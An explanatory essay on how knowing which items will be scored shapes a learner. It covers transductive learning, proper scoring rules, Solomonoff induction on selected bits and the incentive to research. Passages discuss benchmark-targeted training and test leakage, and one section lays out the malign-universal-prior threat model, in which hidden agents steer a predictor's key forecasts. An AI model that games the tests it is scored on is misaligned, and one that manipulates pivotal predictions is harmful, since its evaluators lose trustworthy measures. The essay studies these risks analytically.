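# How knowing which questions will be scored changes what a learner optimises

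## What it means to know which questions will be scored

A scorer can count all of a learner's answers or only some of them. For example, a school might teach twenty topics but examine only five, and a forecasting site might collect probabilities on hundreds of events but rank its forecasters only on the few dozen that have resolved by the deadline. The learner can be a person, an algorithm or a trained model, and it may or may not know beforehand which answers will count.

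The scored subset is the set of questions, or of positions in a sequence, whose answers count towards the score. Off-subset performance is how well the learner does on everything else. An informed learner knows the scored subset before it learns or prepares, while a whole-sequence learner must predict every item without knowing which ones will be scored. Scoring is announced if the scorer reveals the subset beforehand, and hidden if the scorer draws it and keeps it secret until the learner has answered. Specialisation is a shift of effort, data or model capacity towards the scored subset.

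*Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, has a scored subset of this sort. Agents submit probabilities for a round of prediction markets on yes-or-no events, and the score averages over only the markets that have resolved by scoring time. An agent that could guess which markets would resolve early would have a rough idea in advance of which forecasts would be scored.

### Three levels of knowledge

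At minimum, knowing which questions will be scored means knowing which positions in a sequence count. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) describes character recognition as one long sequence that alternates between an image and the code of the letter it shows, where only the codes need to be predicted. The paper also gives a simpler example, a string of bits in which the odd bits are arbitrary and each even bit repeats the odd bit before it. A learner that knows only that the even positions count can't tell from this what any coming bit will be, but it knows it can stop looking for a pattern in the odd bits.

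A learner may instead know what kind of task the test will contain. Developers of AI models are usually in this position, since the format of a well-known test is public and examples of its tasks are easy to find. Benchmark-targeted training, or benchmaxxing, is shaped by this knowledge but does not use the test's actual questions. Test leakage occurs when the test's own questions, answers or hidden grading rules enter the training data. To check for leakage, *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for exact overlaps, near-duplicates and close paraphrases. It compared the wording of the problems but not the reference answers or private scoring criteria, so the check cannot detect a leaked grading rule.

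Short of the answers, the most a learner can know is the exact questions. Theorists study this case as transductive online learning. An opponent fixes the list of questions at the start and shows it to the learner, which then answers them in order and sees the right answer after each one. Hanneke, Moran and Shafer (2023), in *A Trichotomy for Transductive Online Learning*, point out that this leaves the learner uncertain only about the answers. Their example is an airport that knows its flight schedule well ahead and must choose a regular or an extended shift of passport officers for each day, without knowing how many passengers will turn up. They also distinguish a learner that knows the order of the questions from one that knows only the set.

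Seeing the list of questions in advance can greatly reduce a learner's mistakes. Suppose that the questions are numbers, and that the right answer is "yes" above some unknown cut-off and "no" below it. An opponent who makes up the questions along the way can always ask about a number inside the range still in doubt and then declare the learner wrong, so 1,000 questions can produce 1,000 mistakes. If the learner instead sees a list of 1,000 different numbers at the start, only 1,001 patterns of answers are possible, because the cut-off must fall in one of 1,001 places. The learner can answer each question with the majority of the remaining patterns. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of them, so the learner makes at most nine mistakes. Hanneke and colleagues proved that, when the learner has the list, the worst-case number of mistakes must either equal the number of questions, grow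 with the logarithm of that number, as it does here, or stay below a fixed ceiling however long the list gets.

For families of rules with a ceiling on mistakes, the saving is smaller but still large. In *Optimal Mistake Bounds for Transductive Online Learning*, Chase, Hanneke and colleagues (2025) proved that if a learner without the list can limit its mistakes to d in the worst case, the list cannot reduce them below the order of the square root of d, though for some families it does reduce them that far. These results assume a hostile opponent. Chase and colleagues note that when training and test questions are drawn at random from the same source, learners with and without the list need similar numbers of examples. The value of an announcement therefore depends heavily on how the scorer chooses the questions, and a learner facing a fair random draw may gain little from it.

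### When the knowledge arrives

A learner can find out which questions will be scored before it starts learning, when a question is asked, or, if the scoring is hidden, only when it is too late to act on the information. A pupil who has a list of exam topics in September can plan the year around it. A doctor who reads up on a case after the patient arrives has already had general training and is now specialising for one question.

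Learning which questions will be scored can still matter when it happens late. *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible* (2017) compares learners that stop changing before the test with "self-adaptive" ones, which revise themselves after each test question without seeing its answer, and with online learners, which see the answers too. It proves that a single self-adaptive rule succeeds on every source of data where some self-adaptive rule could, but that no rule that stops changing before the test succeeds on every source where some rule of that kind could. In practice, a learner that finds out the questions late can also specialise a temporary copy of itself and keep the original.

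### Proper scoring and the Brier score

Comparing learners requires a score that rewards honest answers. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Brier, who in 1950 looked for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it actually believes. The rule is strictly proper if every other report does worse in expectation. The Brier score, for which lower is better, is (p − y)² for a yes-or-no event, where p is the reported probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

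Take an event with a true chance of 0.7. The loss is (p − 1)² with probability 0.7 and p² with probability 0.3, so the expected loss is

0.7(p − 1)² + 0.3p² = p² − 1.4p + 0.7 = (p − 0.7)² + 0.21.

For a forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance, the expected Brier score of a forecast p is (p − 0.7)² + 0.21. The forecaster controls only the squared term, which is zero at p = 0.7. Exaggerating to 0.9 raises the expected score by 0.04. The remaining 0.21 comes from the event's own uncertainty, and no skill can remove it, which is why Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, warns against assuming that a perfect model would score zero. If the score were instead the absolute difference between p and the outcome (1 or 0), which looks just as reasonable, the same forecaster would do best by claiming certainty, because the expected score, 0.7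 − 0.4p, keeps falling until p reaches 1.

A proper scoring rule rewards honest probabilities only on the questions it scores. If a forecaster knows that a question will not be scored, the score gives it no reason to report 0.7 rather than 0.2, or to work out the probability at all. If it does not know which questions will be scored, and any of them might be, it still does best by reporting its honest probability on every one, provided that whether a question is scored does not depend on how it turns out.

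### A straight line through a curve

Honest reporting does not determine what a learner can learn. Suppose the truth is y = x² at the four points x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the learner can fit only straight lines, with squared error as its loss. If all four points are scored, the best line is y = 3x − 1, which misses each point by exactly 1. If the learner knows that only x = 0 and x = 1 are scored, it fits y = x, which passes through both.

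| x | Truth | 3x − 1 (all four count) | Squared error | y = x (only 0 and 1 count) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 36 |

Knowing which points will be scored lowers the learner's total error on those points from 2 to 0 and raises it on the other two from 2 to 40. If the scorer had picked two points at random and kept them secret, the learner's expected loss would have been half the total error over all four, so it would have chosen the line 3x − 1 again.

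Statisticians know the general form of this well. *Assumption Lean Regression* (Berk, Buja and colleagues, 2018) shows that the best straight line depends on where the x values fall only when the true relationship is curved. *Models as Approximations I* (2014) adds that a wrong model is more likely to look right over a narrow range of x values. The informed learner above has a perfect score on its two points, but that score gives no indication of its error of 36 at x = 3.

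A learner with enough capacity need not make this trade. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, studied learning when the distribution of inputs differs between training and test but the relation between input and answer stays the same. For a broad class of models that can express the true relation, they proved that ordinary fitting, which ignores which inputs will be tested, is as good as any method up to a constant factor. This no longer holds when the model cannot express the true relation. In certain worst cases, the best choice is then to weight each training example by the ratio of its input's frequency in the test to its frequency in training. In the straight-line example those weights are 2, 2, 0 and 0.

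It is tempting to conclude that a bigger model solves the problem. Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008), in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, report that criticism of weighting and answer that an over-complex model makes wildly variable estimates from limited data, so in practice people settle for something in between. There is also a difficulty that capacity cannot touch. Let the learner draw curves. It could now fit all four points exactly, with y = x². But a score on x = 0 and x = 1 does not require it to, because every curve of the form

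y = x + c·x(x − 1)

passes through both scored points, whatever the number c. The total squared error on the other two points is 40(1 − c)². With c = 1 the curve is the truth and the error is 0, with c = 0 it is the old straight line and the error is 40, and with c = −1 the error is 160. All of these learners have the same perfect score. Something other than the score picks between them, such as a built-in preference for simple curves or the accident of where training started.

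*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it could return many predictors with similar error on the tested distribution, and warns that these predictors may behave quite differently on other distributions. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) points out that the objective of minimising error on one domain does not determine how a learner performs outside it.

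A learner can therefore fail on unscored questions for two reasons. The first is limited capacity or effort. The learner can't answer every question well, so doing better on the scored ones means doing worse on the rest, and more capacity or time reduces this loss. The second is that the score doesn't constrain the answers to unscored questions. In that case the learner could have answered everything correctly without lowering its score, and more capacity only gives it more ways to get the unscored questions wrong.

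Both probably appear in an image recognition experiment by Hübotter, Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *Specialization after Generalization*. They argue that even today's large models are short of capacity, and tested this with test-time training, in which a model specialises for each question as it arrives. They kept most of a trained model fixed and refitted its last layer on the training examples most similar to the test image, without adding new data. Accuracy rose from 98.57% to 99.01% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and from 78.33% to 79.39% on the photographs of ImageNet. They then took ten of these refitted layers at random and ran them on the whole test set. Accuracy was 77.04% on the photographs, a small loss, but only 36.38% on the digits.

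Limited capacity explains the gains well, since they shrank as the models grew. In Hübotter and colleagues' stylised case, a model with a quarter as many features as there are concepts has an average error of 0.75 when it must handle all inputs at once, on a scale where always answering zero scores 1. But on the digits, a loss of 62 points for a gain of less than half a point seems too uneven to come from limited capacity alone. A layer refitted on images that resemble one handwritten 4 has little in its objective to keep it accurate on the other digits.

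### What a fair comparison needs

Real cases rarely isolate the effect of knowing which questions will be scored. Doing so requires keeping the learner, the data and the scored questions the same, changing only what the learner knows about the scoring, and also measuring performance on the unscored questions.

Which questions are scored matters because some are harder than others. By Hoessly's arithmetic, a forecaster who reports 0.2 for an event with a true chance of 0.1 worsens their expected score by 0.01. A perfect forecaster's expected score is 0.07 worse on an event with a true chance of 0.2 than on one with a true chance of 0.1. A change of questions can therefore affect scores more than a difference in skill, and a learner that is free to abstain can change which questions it is scored on.

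Keeping the data fixed is harder, since a developer who knows the test will usually collect material that resembles it. Any improvement then combines the effect of knowing the test with the effect of the extra material. The relation between training and test tasks also has to be designed. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI agents improve with experience of business tasks, has 24 groups of tasks, each with five for training and five held out, all set in one shared business environment. It spreads individual rules across the training tasks and recombines them in the test. According to the paper, if the training tasks had demonstrated the test procedure outright, a gain could come merely from reusing a template. If the tasks were unrelated, a failure to improve would show only that there was nothing to carry over.

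Performance on the unscored questions is the measurement people most easily leave out, because they don't need it to compute the score. Without the last two rows of the table above, the learner that drew y = x would look like the better one.

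## Universal predictors scored on every symbol or on marked ones

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a predictor that can learn any pattern a computer could produce. It is a whole-sequence learner. Theorists have since worked out how well it predicts when only some symbols follow a pattern, and how much better it would do if it were given the positions of those symbols.

### Solomonoff's predictor

The predictor reads bits one at a time and gives a probability for each before seeing it. Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction* that it does this by pooling other predictors, called hypotheses. Each hypothesis gives a probability for every next bit and starts with a positive weight, and these weights add up to at most 1. The pooled forecast, or mixture, is the weighted average of the hypotheses' forecasts. After each bit, the predictor multiplies every hypothesis's weight by the probability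 it gave to that bit, then rescales the weights.

A mixture's total log loss is never much worse than that of the best hypothesis in it. The log loss of a forecast is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the bit that occurred. On a sequence of any length, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of any given hypothesis by at most −log of the hypothesis's starting weight, which is 10 bits for a starting weight of 1/1,024.

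Solomonoff's mixture contains every computer program and gives a program k bits long a weight of 2⁻ᵏ. It can also be pictured as a universal computer whose program is a series of coin flips. M(x) is the probability that the computer's output begins with the string x, and the forecast probability that b comes next is M(xb)/M(x).

Some programs print x and then halt, or run forever without printing anything more, so M(x0) + M(x1) is less than M(x). Suppose that M(x) = 0.10, M(x0) = 0.06 and M(x1) = 0.02. The forecasts are then 0.6 for a 0 and 0.2 for a 1, and the missing 0.2 comes from programs that print nothing after x. The normalised version of M divides by M(x0) + M(x1) instead of M(x), which gives 0.75 and 0.25. The choice between the two versions matters here, although it makes no difference for most purposes.

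Leaving out the programs that stop producing output would not help, because no procedure can list exactly the ones that never do. Sterkenburg traces a more basic obstacle to a 1963 argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. A computer can produce this sequence, but the predictor never learns it. The argument fails for M only because M is not computable. A computer can approximate M(x) from below but cannot determine how close the approximation is. M is therefore an ideal that people can prove theorems about but cannot run.

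The main theorem about M bounds its total error on any sequence that some program prints in full. If M gives probability p to the bit that occurs, its error on that bit is 1 − p. A program of k bits that prints the sequence contributes 2⁻ᵏ to M(x) for every opening stretch x. The product of the probabilities p over x equals M(x) up to a constant, so it never falls below about 2⁻ᵏ. The sum of ln(1/p) over all the forecasts is therefore at most k ln 2 plus a constant. Since 1 − p is never more than ln(1/p), the total error has the same bound. For a program of 100 bits, k ln 2 is about 69, and the bound covers the whole infinite sequence.

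### The repeated bit

In the sequence from the previous section, every even bit repeats the odd bit before it, and the odd bits are arbitrary. If no program can produce the odd bits, no program prints the whole sequence, so the theorem does not apply, even though the even bits are easy to predict.

It helps to see where the usual argument breaks down. One hypothesis in the mixture treats the odd bits as fair coin flips and the even bits as copies. M's total log loss exceeds this hypothesis's by at most a constant, and the hypothesis has no loss on the even bits. Rearranging gives

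M's loss on even bits ≤ constant + (coin's loss on odd bits − M's loss on odd bits).

If M does no better than a coin on the odd bits, its loss on the even bits stays below a constant. But if M finds structure in the odd bits and saves 1,000 bits of loss there, the inequality allows 1,000 more bits of loss on the even ones. This is possible because the guarantee covers the whole sequence, including the odd bits, which nobody cares about.

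Lattimore and colleagues proved that the normalised predictor learns the even bits anyway. Their theorem covers any computable rule that, at each point, either predicts the next bit or abstains. If the rule makes infinitely many predictions and all are correct, the probability that the normalised predictor assigns to those bits converges to 1.

The proof uses the programs that break the rule, with each one's output cut off at the first bit that contradicts it. A computer can make this cut because the rule is computable. Each program then prints a single finite string and stops, so the weights of these programs, added up over all the strings they print, cannot exceed 1. M added up over all strings has no such limit, because a program that prints a long string also counts towards M of every prefix of that string.

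Let m(x) be the total weight of programs that print exactly x and then stop. The limit on the rule-breaking programs means M gives each wrong continuation at most a constant times its m-value, and flipping the last bit of a string changes its m-value by at most a constant factor. So the normalised error at a patterned bit is at most a constant times m(x)/M(x), where x is the true sequence up to and including that bit. This ratio goes to zero along every infinite sequence, because stopping at the right place takes extra information. For example, a program that prints zeros forever is short, but one that stops after exactly a million zeros must also contain that number.

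In 2011, Lattimore and colleagues based that last step on an unpublished proof by four other mathematicians, citing it as a private communication. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, could not find a public version, but their own results prove the step. They show that the sum of (m(x)/M(x))^γ along any sequence is finite for every γ above 1, so the ratio must go to zero.

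The unnormalised predictor can fail on the same repeated bits because of the missing probability. Given a number n, we build a string z by appending the opposite bit whenever M assigns more than 2⁻ⁿ to one continuation of z. Each step lowers M(z) by at least 2⁻ⁿ, so the process must end. When it does, M(z0) + M(z1) is at most 2¹⁻ⁿ. M(z) is much larger, roughly 1/n² or more, because a short program that contains n can carry out the procedure and print z. For n = 20, ignoring constants, M(z) is about 1/400, while its two continuations together have about 1/524,000. More than 99.9% of the weight on z therefore belongs to programs that print nothing after it.

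Lattimore and colleagues joined strings of this kind end to end and wrote every bit twice, so that the loss also occurs just before even bits. The unnormalised forecast for the correct bit then keeps falling short of 1, but stays above a fixed positive number. In these cases M has put its weight on the sequence ending rather than come to favour the wrong bit.

Lattimore and colleagues' theorem does not cover rules that abstain by never returning an answer. For example, suppose a sequence records whether each program in a list halts. A rule that runs each program and predicts "halts" if the program stops is right whenever it answers. On the other entries it runs forever, so no algorithm can compute which entries it predicts. They suspected that the theorem fails for rules like this but left the question open.

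### How fast the errors shrink

Convergence says nothing about how much error builds up along the way. Hutter had asked whether the total error on the repeated bits stays finite, as it does when the whole sequence is computable. Bauwens and Kuznetsov proved that it need not. For some choices of the odd bits, the normalised predictor's summed error over the first N bits is at least a constant times

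log N / log log N

for infinitely many N. This grows without limit, but very slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and the constant left out, it is about 4.6 at a million bits and 7.5 at a trillion.

The errors still shrink to zero, like the terms of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, whose sum diverges. If each error is raised to any power γ above 1, the sum becomes finite. When a program of k bits can check whether a string follows the pattern, this sum is at most of the order of k^(2γ)·2^(γk). For plain errors, the sum over the first N bits is at most of the order of k²·2ᵏ·log²N·log²log N. Both bounds are exponential in k, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov do not know whether a polynomial bound holds.

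They obtained a polynomial bound for classification, where the sequence alternates between inputs of any length and one-bit labels. If a k-bit program computes the labels within a fixed computable time limit, the summed power of the errors on the labels is at most on the order of k^(1+γ)·log^(2γ)k, whatever the inputs are. The improvement comes from grouping the possible classifiers. At each label, the construction follows the majority of the remaining classifiers and sets the minority aside for a later group. Every classifier in a later group was in the minority at least once, so each group draws on at most half as many candidates as the one before, and k groups are enough for all the classifiers of fewer than k bits. The majority vote in the previous section's cut-off example works on the same principle.

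The proof of divergence uses a game between two players, Alice and Bob, on a tree whose branches are the possible sequences of odd bits. Bob stands for M and must divide a total probability of 1 among the branches. Alice stands for programs that follow the pattern for a while and then break it, and she places parts of a total weight of 1 at the points where the pattern breaks. Both may add to what they have placed but never take it back, just as approximations to M only grow. The error at a point is roughly Alice's weight there divided by Bob's probability there, and Alice wins if the errors along some branch add up to more than a target.

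Suppose that the target is 1. Alice places 1/4 on the branch 0 and 1/4 on the branch 00, and waits.

- If Bob answers by putting more than 1/2 on branch 0, he has less than 1/2 left for branch 1. Alice places her remaining 1/2 there, and the error is above 1.
- If he puts 1/2 or less on branch 0, he can only hold the target by putting exactly 1/2 on it and passing all of that on to 00. Alice places her remaining 1/2 on 01. Even if Bob raises branch 0 to 1, he can have at most 1/2 on 01, and the errors along that branch are 1/4 + 1 = 5/4.

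If Alice had to reveal all her weights at the start, Bob could always hold the sum to 1. He loses because he has to commit probability to odd bits before he knows where the breaks will be. By playing larger and larger versions of the game, Alice can push the sum past any target. Her strategy is a computer program, so M includes it with some fixed weight and assigns the breaks at least that weight times the probability she assigns them.

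Bauwens and Kuznetsov apply this to the old induction puzzle of whether the sun will rise forever. After a long enough run of zeros, M gives a probability close to 1 that every later bit will be zero. If the zeros occupy only the even positions, then for some choices of the odd bits the forecast for the next zero still approaches 1, but the product of the forecasts for all future zeros is 0. In their story, one person sees only sunrises and random noise, while another also receives a daily message from a black box with no claimed connection to the sun. The second person can become sure that the sun will some day fail to rise, while remaining confident each day that it will rise tomorrow.

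### A learner that ignores the inputs

The informed learner in this setting knows which positions hold labels and uses online algorithmic probability, which Chernov, Shen and colleagues defined in 2008. It works on lists of the form input, label, input, label. Adding an input to the list leaves the list's probability unchanged:

P(x₁, b₁, …, bₙ₋₁, xₙ) = P(x₁, b₁, …, bₙ₋₁).

Adding a label splits that probability between label 0 and label 1, and some may again be lost. The inputs therefore never receive a probability of their own, just as a classifier trained only to predict labels assigns them none. Like M, the universal version gives every list at least a constant fraction of the probability that any other predictor of the same kind gives it.

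Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that if a k-bit program computes the labels, this learner's total error is at most k ln 2 plus a constant, for any sequence of inputs. The proof multiplies the forecasts together as before. Each input contributes a factor of exactly 1, so the product depends only on the label forecasts, and it is at least about 2⁻ᵏ. The bound holds even without normalisation. For a 100-bit classifier, it is again about 69.

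| Learner | What the k-bit program does | Quantity summed | Order of the bound | Value at k = 100, constants left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-sequence | Prints the whole sequence | Error | k ln 2 | 69 |
| Whole-sequence | Checks a general pattern | Squared error | k⁴·2²ᵏ | 1.6 × 10⁶⁸ |
| Whole-sequence | Computes labels within a time limit | Squared error | k³·log⁴k | 2 × 10⁹ |
| Whole-sequence | Checks a pattern or computes labels | Error | None: the sum can diverge | – |
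| Informed | Computes labels | Error | k ln 2 | 69 |

The large numbers in the table are proven upper bounds, and M's actual numbers may be far lower. But the divergence is certain, and it does not require a difficult classifier, since it occurs for some inputs even when every label is 0.

No program can produce these bad inputs, and every computable probability distribution assigns probability zero to the whole set of them. If the inputs come from a process that a computer could simulate, with or without random numbers, the whole-sequence learner's total error on the labels is finite with probability 1.

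A finite total error can still be large. Bauwens and Kuznetsov give the example of telling black-and-white films from colour ones by their video files. The classifier is simple, but any realistic probability distribution over films is very complex. Suppose the classifier takes 100 bits and the distribution a million. The hypothesis in M that combines the two takes about 1,000,100 bits, so the standard argument limits M's expected total error on the labels to about 693,000, compared with 69 for the informed learner. For any process a computer could simulate, then, knowing which positions count does not determine whether the learner eventually succeeds, but it lets the learner avoid modelling films, which could otherwise account for most of its error.

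### Hypotheses that stay silent

A whole-sequence learner can get much the same benefit without knowing which bits will be scored, if its hypotheses can leave some bits unpredicted. In the mixtures described so far, every hypothesis must give a probability for every bit. A rule about even bits must therefore also predict the odd bits, and it loses weight when it predicts them badly.

The remedy is to use the mixture's own forecast wherever a hypothesis makes none. The mixture's forecast then depends on itself, because the average includes that hypothesis, but the equation has a simple solution, which is the weighted average over the hypotheses that do make a forecast. A hypothesis that makes none has, by definition, predicted exactly as well as the mixture, so its weight doesn't change.

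Suppose a mixture gives a starting weight of 1/2 to each of two hypotheses. One is a copying rule that predicts each even bit with certainty and makes no prediction on odd bits. The other is a fair coin that assigns probability 1/2 to either value of every bit. On an odd bit, only the coin makes a prediction, so the mixture's forecast is 1/2 and the weights don't change. On the first even bit, the mixture assigns the correct value a probability of ½·1 + ½·½ = 3/4. The rule assigned it probability 1, so the rule's weight becomes ½ ÷ ¾ = 2/3.

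| Correct even bits so far | Weight of the copying rule | Forecast for the correct next even bit | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 5/6 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 4/5 | 9/10 | 1/10 |
| 3 | 8/9 | 17/18 | 1/18 |

The errors add up to about 0.63 over the infinite sequence, and the total log loss on the even bits approaches ln 2, or about 0.69. A starting weight of 1/2 corresponds to a one-bit description, so this limit equals the bound k ln 2 with k = 1.

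Letting the copying rule stay silent on odd bits matters more against a stronger rival. Suppose the rule must give 1/2 to each odd bit, and the coin is replaced by a hypothesis that predicts every odd bit perfectly but gives 1/2 to each even bit. Both hypotheses then give the truth a probability of 1/2 over each pair of bits, so the rule's weight falls from 1/2 to 1/3 after each odd bit and returns to 1/2 after each even bit. The mixture's error on even bits stays at 1/3 forever, even though the rule predicts all of them correctly. If the rule may stay silent on odd bits, its weight rises from 1/2 to 2/3 to 4/5 and so on, as before.

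M does not fail in this way, because it also contains a program that combines the rival's odd bits with the rule's even bits. The divergence that Bauwens and Kuznetsov found requires odd bits that no single program predicts so well.

The general guarantee follows from how the weights change. Each time a hypothesis makes a forecast, its weight is multiplied by the probability it gave the bit that occurred, divided by the probability the mixture gave that bit. Suppose a rule starts with weight 2⁻ᵏ and is always right when it makes a forecast. Since its weight can never exceed 1, the product of the mixture's probabilities for those bits is at least 2⁻ᵏ, and the mixture's total error on them is at most k ln 2. This holds simultaneously for every such rule on the positions it covers, so the learner gets the same bound as the informed learner without being told which bits will be scored.

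Freund and other learning theorists developed this method in the 1990s and called it sleeping experts, or specialists. An expert is asleep whenever it declines to predict. Scott Garrabrant later used the method in a proposal for subsequence induction, a version of Solomonoff's predictor with limited computing time. Each program may choose which bits to predict, and it counts as asleep if it runs out of time. On the bits a program chooses, the mixture gives the correct answers a probability that is at least a constant fraction of the program's own. The time limits keep the mixture computable, but the proposal worked only under restrictive conditions.

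The device may not work for M itself. The filled-in hypothesis follows the rule on even bits and M's forecasts everywhere else, and those forecasts are harder to compute than the hypotheses in M's mixture. Approximations to M(x) only ever rise, but a forecast is a ratio of two such values, so its approximations can move both up and down. Sterkenburg proves that they cannot always be made to rise. The filled-in hypothesis may therefore not be in the mixture, in which case M is not guaranteed to predict as well as that hypothesis.

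In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) avoids this by changing the kind of computer. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers programs' questions about how programs behave, including programs that use the oracle. A typical question is whether a certain program outputs 1 with a probability above 0.7. If the probability is exactly 0.7, the oracle may answer at random, which prevents the kind of contradiction that Putnam exploited. With such an oracle, a universal predictor can belong to its own list of hypotheses, and other programs on the list can consult its forecasts.

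The filled-in hypothesis is then an ordinary member of the list. Where the rule makes no prediction, the hypothesis and the predictor give the same forecast, so those bits cancel when their losses are compared. For a deterministic rule with a description of K bits, the predictor's total log loss on the bits the rule covers is at most (K + C) ln 2, where C is a fixed constant. This bound requires no assumption about the other bits. Apart from the constants, the predictor matches the informed learner, and it does so for every computable rule at once.

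The result extends to rules that give probabilities, such as "the even bit repeats the odd bit nine times in ten", and to rules that only confine a probability to an interval. Kusum shows that the expected sum of squared distances between the forecasts and the permitted values is at most half of (K + C) ln 2. If C is ignored, the expected number of forecasts off by more than 0.1 over an infinite sequence is at most about 3,500 for a 100-bit rule. Lattimore and colleagues had asked whether the normalised version of M learns rules with probabilities. Kusum answers the question for the reflective predictor but leaves it open for M.

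### Hypotheses that single out the important predictions

The bounds above limit the total error but not where it falls. A total error of 69 would do little harm spread over a million bits, but it could instead cover every one of a few dozen forecasts that someone bases a decision on. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has argued that M's errors would tend to fall on the forecasts that matter most. According to Mark Xu's essay *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, which summarises the reasoning, many programs contain agents with preferences, and these agents will try to influence M and will be able to.

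Some short programs simulate whole universes. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells with a few simple rules, produces rich behaviour. Living things might evolve in some of these universes, and their descendants might care about what happens in other universes where people use M to make decisions. They could arrange for some feature of their world to reproduce the data such a person has seen so far, and then to continue differently at the crucial moment. A program that simulates their world and reads off that feature would be one of M's hypotheses, and it would match the data perfectly until the prediction that counted.

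The weight M gives such a program depends on its length compared with that of the honest alternative. Suppose the data come from a camera. The honest program contains the laws of physics and a pointer that picks out that camera from all the places data could come from. The inhabitants of the other universe imitate only data that matter to somebody. If one data stream in a quadrillion matters, restricting attention to those saves about 50 bits, which multiplies a program's weight by about a quadrillion. The hostile program gets this saving because it has a guess at the scored subset built in, whereas the honest program treats an important camera like any other place in the universe.

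A long-standing sceptic came to accept this part of the argument in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. The essay points out that M includes no assumption that an agent or a computer is doing the predicting, so the data could equally come from inside a star or a cloud of dust. An honest hypothesis needs extra bits to specify that the data come from a sensor attached to a decision maker, whereas beings who care only about decision makers get most of that information without extra bits.

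One objection to the argument is that creatures inside a program cannot see its output. For every program that writes a 1 when some feature of their world changes, there is an equally long one that writes a 0, so they cannot know what effect their actions will have. Christiano replies that they don't need to know, because they can encode the whole data stream in the way they think is most likely to be read correctly. Programs that misread it will fail to match the data from the start and be eliminated, and those that remain will output the intended message.

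Another objection is that if importance is such a useful clue, a program could use it directly, by searching for data streams that matter to decision makers and printing them faithfully, without any hostile creatures. Christiano doubts that such a program would be shorter than one that reads off some simple feature an advanced civilisation could control.

The essay *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* questions whether the argument makes sense at all. M is uncomputable, so nobody inside a program can compute it or simulate anyone who uses it, and it is unclear what it would mean for them to search for universes where someone uses it. Christiano answers this sort of worry by saying that the users and the creatures only need to reason about M in general terms, as people do when they prove theorems about it. That seems to replace one difficulty with another, because the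 creatures must then guess how the users' rough reasoning will go.

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* also lists many conditions the hostile universe must meet. Its physics must be simple, and intelligent life must arise fairly early, because pointing to a very late moment takes extra bits. The inhabitants must care a great deal about other universes and have enough computing power to simulate them, and they may have to coordinate with rivals who have the same idea. The essay adds that the threat fades with time. Only a limited number of moments have short descriptions, so pivotal ones among them become rarer, and each one that passes without interference lowers the weight of the hypotheses that predicted interference. This decline may be too slow to help for many years. The essay finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument, but guesses that M is probably not malign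 in practice.

Both sides agree that the answer depends on which programs are shorter, but neither can calculate the lengths. There may not even be a single answer. Sterkenburg notes that the length of the shortest description of a given string can differ by any amount from one universal computer to another. For a fixed pair of computers the difference is bounded, which is enough for theorems about infinite sequences but not to settle whether a hostile program is 20 bits shorter than an honest one when somebody has to decide.

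## Scoring rules, effort and the choice to announce the questions

A universal predictor weighs every program without effort, but forecasters and pupils have to spend time or money to learn more about a question. The way a scorer picks questions therefore affects what they know as well as what they report. If the scorer hides which questions will be scored, a forecaster has just as much reason to be honest as when they are announced, but possibly much less reason to do research.

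### Ten questions and the price of research

Suppose each question counts with a fixed probability q above zero, and the draw does not depend on the forecasts or the outcomes. The expected Brier loss of every forecast is then q times what it would be if the question were certain to count, so the honest forecast still has the smallest expected loss and the rule stays proper. But q also multiplies the forecaster's expected gain from learning more.

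Suppose a forecaster faces ten independent questions. Without research, the forecaster gives each a probability of 0.5 and expects a loss of 0.25 on it. Researching a question takes effort equivalent to a loss of 0.05 and moves the forecast to 0.9 or 0.1, which cuts the expected loss on the forecast to 0.09. Research therefore reduces the expected loss by 0.16 if the question is sure to count, and by 0.16q if it counts with probability q.

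If two of the ten questions are scored and the forecaster doesn't know which, researching a question is worth 0.032, too little to justify the effort, so the forecaster researches none. If four are scored, researching a question is worth 0.064, and the forecaster researches all ten. If the scorer announces which questions count, the forecaster researches exactly those.

| Scored questions | Scoring | Questions researched | Expected loss on the scored questions | Expected loss on all ten |
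|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Announced | 2 | 0.18 | 2.18 |
| 2 | Hidden | 0 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| 4 | Announced | 4 | 0.36 | 1.86 |
| 4 | Hidden | 10 | 0.36 | 0.90 |

With four scored questions, the expected score is the same whether or not the scorer announces them. Performance differs only on the unscored questions, where the loss per question is 0.25 after an announcement and 0.09 without one. The forecaster would prefer the announcement because it reduces the effort spent on research from 0.50 to 0.20.

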